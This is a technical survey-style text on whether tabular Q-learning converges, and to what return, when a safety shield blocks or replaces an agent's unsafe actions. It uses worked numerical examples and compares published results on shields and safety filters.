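# Convergence and optimality of Q-learning under preemptive and post-posed shields

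## Q-learning, shields and three ways of losing return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It tries to learn a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over many steps. Trial and error is a problem when some errors are unacceptable, such as a delivery drone hitting a building. A negative reward for each collision will make collisions rarer, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that such penalties don't guarantee safety, even after the agent has stopped exploring and chooses the actions it has learned are best.

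A shield is a program that gives a safety guarantee by stopping an agent from taking unsafe actions, both during training and afterwards. Engineers compute it in advance from a safety rule and a model of danger. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions from the available options before the agent chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both designs and takes the idea of a shield from earlier work on enforcing rules in running software.

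Q-learning is one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, and it has been proven to find the best way of acting in the long run. The proof does not cover a shield, a second program that edits the agent's choices. This raises the questions of whether Q-learning still converges under a shield, what it converges to, and how much reward the agent loses.

### Q-learning without a shield

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one action for each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by gamma to the power k, where the discount factor gamma lies between 0 and 1. With gamma at 0.9,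 a reward of 10 one step ahead is worth 9 now. Because outcomes are usually random, the return of a policy means its expected return.

The action value Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies an equation that refers back to itself:

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + gamma × max over b of Q*(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, and b runs over the actions available there. An agent that knows these values needs no model of the environment. It can take the action with the highest value in each state, and that "greedy" policy is optimal.

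Q-learning estimates the values from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, filled at the start with arbitrary numbers. After each step it changes a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − alpha) × old Q(s, a) + alpha × [ r + gamma × max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

The step size alpha sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. The bracket is one random sample of the right-hand side of the equation above, with the current estimates in place of the true values. The maximum in it uses the next action with the highest value in the table, whether or not the agent then takes it. Q-learning is therefore an "off-policy" algorithm. Singh and colleagues explain that such algorithms may learn about actions other than the ones the agent executes. This matters when a shield executes a different action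 from the one the agent chose.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets the step-size condition, but a constant step size does not. The infinite sum lets an entry move arbitrarily far from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise from single samples die away. Watkins and Dayan remark that, in a random environment, no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy without repeating state-action pairs infinitely often.

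Their proof represents each experience as a card in a deck. Replaying cards from the deck by a certain random procedure defines an artificial MDP whose optimal action values are exactly the current entries of the table. As the deck grows, the artificial MDP becomes more like the real one, and its optimal action values approach those of the real MDP.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a different proof that is easier to extend. It uses an operation F that replaces every entry of a table with the expected value of the bracket. When the entries of a list change, their maximum changes by no more than the largest change in any entry. F multiplies this maximum by gamma, so applying F to any two tables reduces the largest gap between them to at most gamma times its previous size. Applying F repeatedly therefore shrinks the distance to Q*, and Q-learning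 is a noisy version of this process that updates one entry at a time.

In this version of the theorem, the available actions may differ from state to state (Watkins and Dayan mention the same extension in a note), and the choice of action may depend on everything that has happened so far. The theorem therefore still applies when a shield removes some of the agent's actions.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, verified the result in Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives from it that the return of the greedy policy also approaches the optimum. But the result only covers Q-learning with values stored in a table. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways, and many shielding experiments use neural networks.

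### From a safety rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues write safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step") to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A statement in this language is a safety rule if every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If the drone hits the building, for example, it has broken the rule against collisions whatever happens later. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because no finite delay proves that the drone never will.

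Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new inflow setting must last at least three seconds to spare the valve. One part of the rule is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A standard procedure translates any such rule into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads events one by one and enters an error state when one violates the rule. For the valve, the automaton's state records how recently the setting changed.

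The other ingredient is an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment. It has to be conservative, meaning that it includes every behaviour the real environment can show, and it usually includes more. For the tank, it contains little beyond the facts that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litres flow out. It contains no probabilities and omits the heater's energy consumption, which the agent is supposed to learn about.

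The automaton and the abstraction together define a two-player safety game. One player picks the actions. The opponent picks what the environment does, within the limits of the abstraction, and wins if the automaton ever reaches its error state. Könighofer and colleagues describe turning the MDP into a game as removing the probabilities from the possible outcomes and letting the opponent choose among them, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a near-certain one.

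The winning region is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid error states forever. The procedure for finding it starts with all non-error states and repeatedly removes those in which every action allows the opponent a reply leading outside the set, until no more can be removed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture notes by Alechina and Logan, illustrates this with a game that has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "go". Only state 2 is an error. In state 1 the opponent can force a move to state 2 whatever the agent does, so the first pass removes state 1. In state 0 the agent can remain there by choosing "stay". The winning region is therefore state 0 alone, and "stay" is the only safe action in it.

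In each winning state, the shield then permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and with up to 2 litres per second flowing in and nothing flowing out, 94 litres could become 100.

Solving the game takes time proportional to its size. The tank example needs only 602 states, but Alechina and Logan point out that in general the game can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the safety rule.

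Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it blocks an action only if there is some MDP, consistent with the abstraction and with events so far, in which taking that action would lead to a violation with positive probability no matter what the agent did next. That MDP need not be the real one, so a shield built from a crude abstraction can meet this standard and still block many harmless actions.

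### Where the shield sits

At the start of each step, a preemptive shield uses the safety-relevant part of the current state and its own memory to give the agent a list of permitted actions. The agent picks one, and the environment carries it out and returns the next state and a reward. The agent then updates its Q-table, and the shield updates its memory with the action taken. In software, the list is often a mask, with a true-or-false value for each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on shielding software, uses a wrapper around the environment to supply the mask at every training step.

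In effect, the agent acts in a restricted MDP, which lacks the blocked actions and whose states include the shield's memory. The states must include this memory because the water level alone does not determine which actions are permitted. At 50 litres, for example, the agent may close a valve that has been open for ten seconds but not one that it opened a second ago. The maximum in the Q-learning update must also be taken over permitted actions only, since the table holds no evidence about the others.

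With a post-posed shield, the agent first chooses any action. If the action is permitted, the shield passes it on. Otherwise the shield substitutes a permitted one, which in the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues is arbitrary but fixed for each situation. The environment executes the action it receives and returns the next state and reward. The agent can update the entry for the executed action in the ordinary way, but if the shield made a substitution, it also needs a rule for whether and how to update the entry for the action it originally chose.

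Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways for the agent to learn from an action that the shield overrides. It can record a punishment for that action, and so learn to avoid it without suffering the consequences, or it can credit the action with the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, the agent has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, because choosing it is harmless. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed, because anything else can disrupt the link between an action and its consequences.

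In one refinement, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first permitted one. This leaves more of the decision with the agent and allows several updates in one step.

We can also treat a post-posed shield as part of the environment. The agent then faces a filtered MDP, in which every action remains available but some no longer have their original effects. The agent needs no modification and no information about the shield, so a post-posed shield also works with the many learning algorithms with no version that accepts a mask.

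Preemptive and post-posed shields permit the same policies. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to convert one into the other. The set of choices that a post-posed shield would leave unchanged is a preemptive shield, and adding a rule for replacing all other choices makes it post-posed again. Any difference in the final return must therefore come from what the agent learns.

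### Splitting the loss

Let V_free be the best return of any policy at all, V_safe the best return of any policy that obeys the safety rule, and V_shield the best return of any policy that the given shield permits. All three refer to the same starting state. If V_learned is the return of the policy that the agent has learned and that the system actually executes, then

V_free − V_learned = (V_free − V_safe) + (V_safe − V_shield) + (V_shield − V_learned)

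V_free minus V_safe is the return lost because the rule forbids something profitable. V_safe minus V_shield is the return lost to over-blocking, which occurs when a shield blocks safe policies. V_shield minus V_learned is the learning shortfall. None of the three can be negative as long as the shield lets no unsafe policy through. The convergence theorem applies only to the learning shortfall, so a Q-learner can converge to the best permitted policy and still earn very little if either of the other two losses is large.

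In a small example with gamma at 0.9, a vehicle starts in state s0 and can take a long road or a short one. The short road leads to a second decision in state s1.

| State | Action | Outcome | Value if nothing is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | long | ends with reward 7.5 | 7.5 |
| s0 | short | leads to s1 with reward 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| s1 | fast | ends with reward 10 (probability 0.9) or crashes with reward 0 (probability 0.1) | 9 |
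| s1 | slow | ends with reward 8 | 8 |
| s1 | retreat | ends with reward 2 | 2 |

Without any rule, the best policy is to take short and then fast, and V_free is 8.1. If crashes are forbidden outright, the best remaining action in s1 is slow, which is worth 8 there but only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from s0. The long road is worth 7.5, so the rule changes the best decision in s0 even though it restricts an action in s1. V_safe is therefore 7.5, and the rule reduces the return by 0.6.

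Solving the safety game for this MDP gives a shield that blocks only the fast action. State s1 is in the winning region because the slow and retreat actions never lead to a crash, so the short road stays open. The shield permits the best safe policy, so V_shield equals V_safe and over-blocking loses no return.

Suppose instead that a cruder model of danger led the shield to block the long road as well. The best permitted policy would be short, then slow, with V_shield at 7.2 and 0.3 of return lost to over-blocking. If the agent then wrongly settled on retreat, it would collect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, a learning shortfall of 5.4. Most of the total loss of 6.3 would come from this failure of learning, and only about a tenth from the safety requirement itself.

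### Where researchers disagree

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that the widely perceived trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent". They study safety filters, which do the same job as a post-posed shield but work directly on the original, often continuous, states, whereas a shield works from a finite abstraction. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that intervenes if and only if an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs then also converges on the filtered MDP, and an optimal policy learned there, run through the same filter, achieves as high a return as the best policy that never fails. Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that learning converges under a shield because a shield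 and an MDP together form another MDP.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) are much less optimistic about overriding. They examine projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe action, and find it "generally disruptive in the context of Q-learning" because the closest safe action may not be the best one. They propose optimising the action values directly over the safe actions, which is what a preemptive shield makes the agent do when the set of actions is finite.

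For Heck and colleagues, the problem is that a shield may permit very little. A classical shield, which is derived from a safety game, blocks every action that could later lead to a bad state with any positive probability, and "may thus block most actions". They still call such shields maximally permissive because a classical shield allows every policy that is free of all risk, but in many environments few or no such policies exist.

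Some of this disagreement comes from how the papers define a safe policy. Oh and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best one that never fails, so the 0.6 lost in the example does not count against the filter. Heck and colleagues call a policy safe if its probability of failure is no higher than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, short followed by fast would be a safe policy, V_safe would rise to 8.1, and the same 0.6 would count as a loss from over-blocking, even though the shield and the MDP are unchanged.

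The worry about overriding is more substantive, and it depends on how the agent credits an overridden action. In the example, a post-posed shield has to replace fast with either slow or retreat, and the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues allows both. Depending on the crediting, the table entry for fast may come to reflect a punishment, the value of slow or the value of retreat. The largest entry in s1 then affects the choice between the two roads.

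How much the shield permits also matters for the optimistic result of Oh and colleagues, because their theorem assumes the best case, a perfect filter. They report that the exact method of computing such a filter does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, and their own experiments rely on neural approximations.

Finally, the shield may change during training, in which case the agent no longer has the constant transition probabilities of an MDP. Könighofer and colleagues therefore claim convergence only for shields whose restrictions and corrections do not change over time. The newer method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless keeps adapting the shield to new data during Q-learning. *RECREG* (2026) includes a convergence result for Q-learning with a safety test that varies during training, provided that the test's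 errors vanish in the limit.

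## The case that a shield costs nothing among safe policies

The optimistic position combines two claims that need different assumptions. The first is that Q-learning under a shield converges to the best policy the shield permits, so its return approaches V_shield. This holds even for crude shields. The second is that V_shield equals V_safe, which is true only if the shield permits at least one of the best safe policies. Alshiekh and colleagues argued for convergence in 2017 and supplied most of what the equality requires. Oh and colleagues stated both claims in one theorem in 2025.

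### The restricted MDP

For a preemptive shield with finitely many memory states q, each state in the restricted MDP of Alshiekh and colleagues is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and a memory state. When the agent takes a permitted action, the environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability as in the original MDP, and the shield's update rule determines the next memory state q′ from q, s and the action. The rewards stay the same.

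The restricted MDP is an ordinary MDP, because the probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current pair and the action. Its policies are the permitted policies of the original MDP, and each has the same return in both. The best return in the restricted MDP is therefore V_shield.

For any table Q with one entry for each pair and permitted action, the Bellman operator T computes a new table:

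(TQ)((s, q), a) = expected value of [ r + gamma × max over b permitted in (s′, q′) of Q((s′, q′), b) ]

Apart from the larger states, the only change from Q-learning without a shield is that the maximum is taken over permitted actions. The argument behind Tsitsiklis's proof still holds, because the maximum of a shorter list also changes by no more than the largest change in any entry. So if two tables differ by at most d in every entry, they differ by at most gamma × d in every entry after one application of T.

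Such an operator is a contraction. With gamma at 0.9, two tables that start 10 apart are less than 0.1 apart after 44 applications. From any starting table, repeated applications of T converge to the only table that T leaves unchanged, which holds the true action values of the restricted MDP. The proof holds however many actions the shield removes, provided every state has at least one permitted action and the list of permitted actions is the same for both tables.

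Tsitsiklis's convergence theorem therefore applies. If the rewards and step sizes meet its conditions and the agent tries every permitted action infinitely often in every pair (s, q), the table converges to these values with probability 1, and the greedy policy's return approaches V_shield.

In the vehicle example, where the shield blocks only the fast action, the entries for the short and long roads converge to 7.2 and 7.5. Once every error in the table is below 0.15, the long road has the higher entry and the greedy policy achieves exactly V_shield, even though the table is still changing.

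Suppose, in the same example, that the maximum includes the blocked action fast, whose entry starts at 10. The agent never takes fast, so the entry never changes. The short road then appears to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent takes it, but its real return is only 7.2. High starting values are a common way to encourage exploration. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) use them for this purpose in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, where they run Q-learning inside a set of safe policies.

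A shield can also limit exploration. If the only way out of a region requires a blocked action, an agent trained in a single endless run can't leave the region once it enters. Training in episodes that restart from the beginning solves this problem. The agent doesn't need to explore states that permitted actions can't reach, because no permitted policy visits them.

For a post-posed shield, Alshiekh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the filtered MDP. The maximum is over all actions, and the contraction proof still holds.

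### What the convergence argument needs

Alshiekh and colleagues require the agent to observe the shield's memory as well as the state of the environment. One rule in their grid-world experiments shows why. A robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Suppose that arriving counts as the first step, each decision to stay earns a reward of 1, and leaving ends the run with no reward. The robot can then stay once before it must leave, so it earns a total reward of 1 on the bomb.

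A table with separate rows for the first and second step gives the correct values. On the second step the robot can only leave, which is worth 0, so on the first step staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. But if the table has a single row for the bomb, the target for staying is 1 plus 0.9 times its own current value, and the entry converges to 10. The agent will then give up much better options elsewhere to reach a bomb that is worth only 1.

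The agent could avoid this error by using the shield's current list of permitted actions in the update, but that does not work in general. If the rule allowed three steps, the robot would have the same two permitted actions on the first and second steps, but staying would be worth 1.9 on the first and 1 on the second, and a single entry cannot hold both values.

With a post-posed shield, hiding the shield's memory from the agent causes a different error. Suppose that under the two-step rule the shield turns a second "stay" into "leave", and the agent credits the outcome to "stay". The entry for staying then averages two outcomes, weighted by how often the agent tries to stay. It settles at about 0.91 if the agent nearly always tries to stay, and at 5 if it tries one time in ten. The limit of Q-learning therefore depends on how the agent explores, because what the agent observes is no longer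 enough to predict what its action will do. In an MDP, the limit would be the same for any exploration that keeps trying every action in every state.

The agent doesn't need the shield's memory if two conditions hold. First, the rule must apply to each moment separately, like "never touch a wall", so that the safety automaton needs no memory. Second, the latest observation of the environment must determine the state of the abstraction. The permitted actions then depend only on s, and the restricted MDP has the same states as the original. The vehicle example meets both conditions, but the bomb rule fails the first.

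The shorter version of the paper, which Alshiekh and colleagues published at a conference in 2018, omits these conditions but keeps the conclusion drawn from them. It therefore reads as if observing the environment were always enough, and the bomb rule is a counterexample to that.

This concerns only convergence. A post-posed shield keeps the system safe whatever the agent observes, and it can protect a policy already trained without one.

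A post-posed shield must also choose its replacements with probabilities that stay constant throughout training. These probabilities may depend on the state, the shield's memory and the action or ranked list that the agent submitted. Suppose that in s1 the shield replaces the first attempt at fast with slow, the next two with retreat, the next four with slow, and so on in blocks of doubling length. If the step sizes weight all samples equally, the entry for fast swings between about 6 and 4 forever. No fixed transition probabilities describe what the action does, so there is no MDP, the entry has no true value to approach, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. This does little harm in the example, because slow has its own entry, which converges to 8 and stays the highest.

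In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) meet this condition with a guard that draws the replacement uniformly at random from the permitted actions. In the example, fast would then be worth (8 + 2) / 2 = 5. They prefer this to a fixed replacement because it makes the outcome of an unsafe action more variable, which they expect will teach the agent to avoid it.

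Finally, the shield must always permit at least one action. Otherwise the agent has no legal move and the maximum in the Bellman operator is undefined. A shield that looks only one step ahead can fail to meet this requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. If the shield blocks only the final action that takes the car over, the car may arrive too fast for any action to save it.

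Their own construction avoids such dead ends. The procedure that computes the winning region removes every state in which no action is certain to keep the game inside the region. A game that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, and the list of permitted actions is never empty.

The argument assumes that the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, this counts as a win for the agent in the game. From then on, the shield permits every action and so no longer protects the agent.

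### Which actions the shield has to block

Convergence does not guarantee a high return. Under the cruder shield from the vehicle example, which also blocks the long road, Q-learning converges just as reliably, but to a return of 7.2 instead of 7.5. To compare V_shield with V_safe, we need to know which actions a shield blocks unnecessarily.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if there is good reason to, judging by the abstraction alone. Suppose the shield blocks an action a after some sequence of events. They construct an MDP whose states combine the states of the abstraction with the possible observations, and they make all allowed successors equally likely. Every development that the abstraction allows then has a positive probability. This MDP is consistent with the abstraction and with the events so far.

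The shield blocks a, so taking it could lead out of the winning region, and from there the opponent in the safety game can force a violation. Because the rule is a safety rule, the violation happens after finitely many moves. In the artificial MDP, chance replaces the opponent and can produce the same winning moves. If n moves are enough and each has at most k possible outcomes, the probability of a violation is at least 1/kⁿ, whatever the agent does after taking a. With three outcomes and four moves, that is at least 1 in 81. A shield that permitted a would therefore fail in the artificial MDP.

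So no shield that guarantees the rule in every MDP consistent with the abstraction can permit more. With a crude abstraction, V_shield may still be below V_safe.

But suppose the abstraction is exact, meaning it allows a development only if this has a positive probability in the real MDP. It need not contain the probabilities. The argument then also works in the real MDP. After a blocked action, the opponent's winning moves can occur by chance, so the agent risks breaking the rule whatever it does next. A policy that obeys the rule with certainty therefore never takes a blocked action in any situation it can reach. The shield never interferes with such a policy, so V_shield equals V_safe. Alshiekh and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, although they describe the abstractions in their grid worlds as precise.

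Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, had already reached this conclusion for a different kind of problem, a game between a system and an uncontrolled environment. Every move has a certain effect, and a strategy's return is the reward it gets against the worst possible opponent. They first compute a maximally permissive strategy, which includes every way of obeying the safety rule, and remove all other moves from the game. Then they run a variant of Q-learning that assumes the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the system. For safety rules that relate only the present and the next step, they prove that the result is optimal among all strategies that obey the rule.

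In one test, a robot on a 4-by-4 grid has to avoid another robot and earns 1 whenever the two are diagonal to each other. With gamma at 0.9, no strategy can earn more than 10 if a diagonal position is immediately available, or more than 9, 8.1 and 7.29 if it is one, two or three steps further away. The learned values converged to exactly these four numbers.

Maximally permissive strategies exist for every safety rule, but not for rules in general. Wen and colleagues give the example of a system that earns a reward of 10 for every step it spends in a certain state but must eventually leave. Leaving later always earns more, and never leaving breaks the rule, so there is no best policy. A list of permitted actions can't capture this rule either, because staying for one more step never breaks it.

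They also measured how much return is lost by enforcing such a rule with something stricter. On a 3-by-3 grid, the robot had to avoid collisions and keep returning to one of two cells. A permissive strategy without memory gave a learned return of 5.74. They then replaced the open-ended requirement with a limit on the number of moves between visits, which makes it a safety rule. The return rose to 8.09 with a limit of 4 and to 9.86 with a limit of 20. As the restriction loosened, the number of learning iterations also rose, from 190,000 to 5.34 million.

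The equality of V_shield and V_safe also depends on the rule being absolute. Junges and colleagues point out that learning inside a set that contains every safe policy would give the best safe policy. But they define safety by a limit on the probability of failure, and they found no efficient way to represent the whole set under that definition.

### The theorem for perfect filters

Oh and colleagues start from a safety-critical MDP, an MDP with a set of failure states. The agent should earn the highest expected return among policies that avoid the failure states forever with probability 1. They chose this definition over the more common constrained MDP, which only limits the expected total cost of failures and so allows rare ones.

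The safe set is the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the system forever. An action is safe if all its possible next states lie in the safe set. For a finite MDP with an exact abstraction and a rule that needs no memory, the safe set is the shield's winning region, and the safe actions are those the shield permits.

A perfect filter φ turns each chosen action a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a). It has two properties:

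- φ(s, a) is a safe action for every a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. In the filtered MDP, choosing action a in state s gives the reward and next-state probabilities of taking φ(s, a). Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, rewards and transition probabilities never change. They also assume some technical conditions that make the expected values well defined.

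Their theorem has three parts. The safety part is that the system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm the agent uses. It follows by induction, because each episode starts in the safe set and the filter executes only actions that keep the system there.

The convergence claim carries over from ordinary MDPs because the filtered MDP also has constant probabilities and bounded rewards. The usual conditions on step sizes and exploration must still hold. For tabular Q-learning, this means the agent must keep trying all actions in all reachable safe states, including the actions that the filter overrides. Some algorithms are only guaranteed to find a policy that small changes cannot improve, and the filter does not strengthen that guarantee.

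The optimality claim is that if a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within a small ε of the best possible, then running that policy through the same filter is safe and gives a return within ε of V_safe. The claim allows this gap because a continuous problem may have no policy that achieves the best return exactly.

To prove the optimality claim, we have to show that the best return in the filtered MDP is neither lower nor higher than V_safe.

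A shield does not lower the best return among safe policies, because it leaves every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a policy takes an unsafe action in a state it can reach. The next state then has a positive probability of lying outside the safe set, and no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from there. If one were, the states it might visit could be added to the safe set, but that set is already the largest of its kind. A policy that never fails therefore takes only safe actions in the states it can reach. The shield doesn't change these actions, so the policy earns the same return with or without it.

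The optimal return in the filtered MDP is also no higher than V_safe, because every executed policy is safe. For any policy in the filtered MDP, even one that always chooses unsafe actions, the system executes each safe action b with the combined probability of all the choices that the filter turns into b. These probabilities define a policy for the original MDP that never fails and earns the same return as the agent collects in the filtered MDP. That return cannot exceed V_safe, the most that any safe policy can earn.

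The two best returns are therefore equal. The executed policy's return also equals the chosen policy's return in the filtered MDP, so the executed policy falls short of the best safe policy by the same ε by which the chosen policy falls short of the optimum in the filtered MDP.

Oh and colleagues prove the equality slightly differently, by comparing Bellman operators. A perfect filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, so maximizing over all actions after filtering gives the same value as maximizing over only the safe actions. The filtered and safety-critical MDPs therefore have the same Bellman operator and the same fixed point. The same comparison works for any fixed set of permitted actions, so the best return in a filtered MDP is V_shield even if the shield is far from perfect.

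In the vehicle example, the choice of replacement changes the entry for fast, but not the decision between the roads:

| Replacement for fast | Value of fast | Highest value in s1 | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retreat | 2 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Slow or retreat at random | 5 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Always slow | 8 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

These values are for the filtered MDP, where the agent credits each chosen action with whatever followed; other update rules can give other results. In the last row, fast and slow are tied, so an agent that starts in s1 may well settle on fast. It earns 8 with the filter on but would crash one time in ten without it, so the optimality claim applies only to policies that run through the same filter after training.

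The theorem describes only the limit of learning. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work.

### How new the theorem is

Oh and colleagues present this as the first proof that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the return an agent reaches in the limit. The obvious predecessor is the work of Alshiekh and colleagues, which showed that learning converges under both kinds of shield, so Q-learning reaches V_shield, and that their shield permits as much as the abstraction allows. It contains no theorem about V_safe in the actual environment. Such a theorem follows from the minimal-interference proof in a few lines if the abstraction is exact, but it is false if the abstraction is coarse.

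Oh and colleagues set shields aside because shields rely on finite abstractions. This distinguishes shields from filters in continuous systems, but not in a finite MDP with an exact abstraction.

Hunt and colleagues came closer. They treat their guard as a wrapper around the environment and prove both directions of the optimality argument. Every safe policy has the same transitions and expected rewards with or without the wrapper, and every policy in the wrapped environment corresponds to a safe policy in the original one. They conclude that "no reward is lost except where required by safety". In their proof, however, a safe action is one that their checker accepts. The checker works from images, where object positions may be slightly off, so it must keep a margin around obstacles and may reject harmless actions. They therefore prove that the agent can reach V_shield, which equals V_safe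 only if the checker makes no such mistakes.

Their theorem also has a gap in its wording. They assume that an algorithm converges to the best policy in the original environment and conclude that it converges to the best safe policy behind the guard. An algorithm that ignores all experience and always returns "short, then fast" is a counterexample. That policy is the best one in the vehicle example without a rule, but behind the guard, with its random replacements, it earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while V_safe is 7.5. For the conclusion to hold, the algorithm must converge to the best policy in every MDP of a class that includes the guarded one, as Oh and colleagues assume.

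Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, which appeared a month before the paper by Oh and colleagues. They prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. They count an action as safe if some policy can still keep the system safe afterward, and they assume that the safe actions form a convex set. In practice, engineers often get a convex set by leaving out some safe actions, and then the theorem is again about V_shield.

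Oh and colleagues rightly object that neither of these two papers characterises the largest safe set, which is needed to rule out that the filter blocks a better safe policy. They prove that the filter preserves the best safe policy in random environments with expected returns and continuous states, and they combine this result with the convergence argument. Wen and colleagues had proved the corresponding result ten years earlier for games without chance and for worst-case returns. Oh and colleagues are therefore right to claim that their full theorem is the first, but the idea that a sufficiently permissive restriction preserves the best safe policy is older.

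## The case that overriding actions spoils what Q-learning learns

The theorem of Oh and colleagues depends on how the agent learns from an override. In the filtered MDP, the agent credits each action it proposes with whatever happened next, even if the shield executed a different action. With some other ways of learning from overrides, the agent settles on a policy that earns less than V_shield.

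After an override, the agent knows which action it proposed, which action the shield executed, and what followed. It can then do one of the following:

- update only the entry for the executed action
- update the entry for the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one, and perhaps the executed action's entry too
- punish the proposed action
- submit a ranked list of actions in the first place, and update every overridden action on the list as well as the executed one

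The table shows the results of the rules for single proposals in the vehicle example. The shield blocks only the fast action in s1, so V_shield is 7.5, the value of the long road. The entry for fast starts at 10. The last row is for an agent trained without a shield and given one afterwards.

| What the agent updates after an override | Value it assigns to s1 | Entry for short | Return if the shield substitutes slow | Return if it substitutes retreat |
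|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action, with the maximum over all actions | 10 | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Executed action, with maximum and choice limited to permitted actions | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Proposed action, with the executed outcome | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Proposed action, with the executed outcome minus 1 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Nothing, because training is over | 9 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

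### Crediting only the executed action

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Könighofer and colleagues both advise that value estimates should come from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. This is sound for the entries that get updated, because each one moves towards the true outcome of its own action. But the shield never executes the action fast in s1, so that entry keeps its arbitrary starting value, and the maximum in the Q-learning update can still select it.

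Writing Q₀ for the starting table, the values solve

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + gamma × the larger of (max over permitted b of Q(s′, b)) and (max over blocked b of Q₀(s′, b)) ]

The right-hand side is still a contraction, because taking the maximum of a number and a constant cannot increase the gap between two Q-tables. Q-learning therefore converges as reliably as before, but to the values of a fictitious MDP. In this MDP, each blocked action ends the episode with a reward equal to that action's initial Q-value.

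This is why the short road looked worth 9 in the vehicle example when the estimate for fast started at 10. With a post-posed shield, the agent then proposes fast in s1 and the shield substitutes another action. Depending on the substitute, the agent earns 7.2 or 1.8, when it could have earned 7.5.

The agent makes this mistake for any starting value above 7.5 / 0.9, or about 8.33. Between 8 and 8.33, the entry for short is too high but still below 7.5, so the agent chooses the correct road. At 8 or below, the starting value has no effect on the limit in s0. The problem therefore doesn't appear here if the table starts at zero, but it can appear in other environments. In a maze where every step gives a reward of -1, all true values are negative, so a starting value of zero is too high for every blocked action. The agent would be drawn to places where the shield blocks something.

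The remedy is to take the maximum over permitted actions only. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write the update this way in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* for a deep Q-network, which stores the action values in a neural network. They apply the same restriction when the agent chooses an action, which also matters. Suppose the long road were worth only 5 and the agent restricted only the maximum. It would correctly value the short road at 7.2 and take it, but then propose fast in s1 and end up with 1.8 if the shield substituted retreat.

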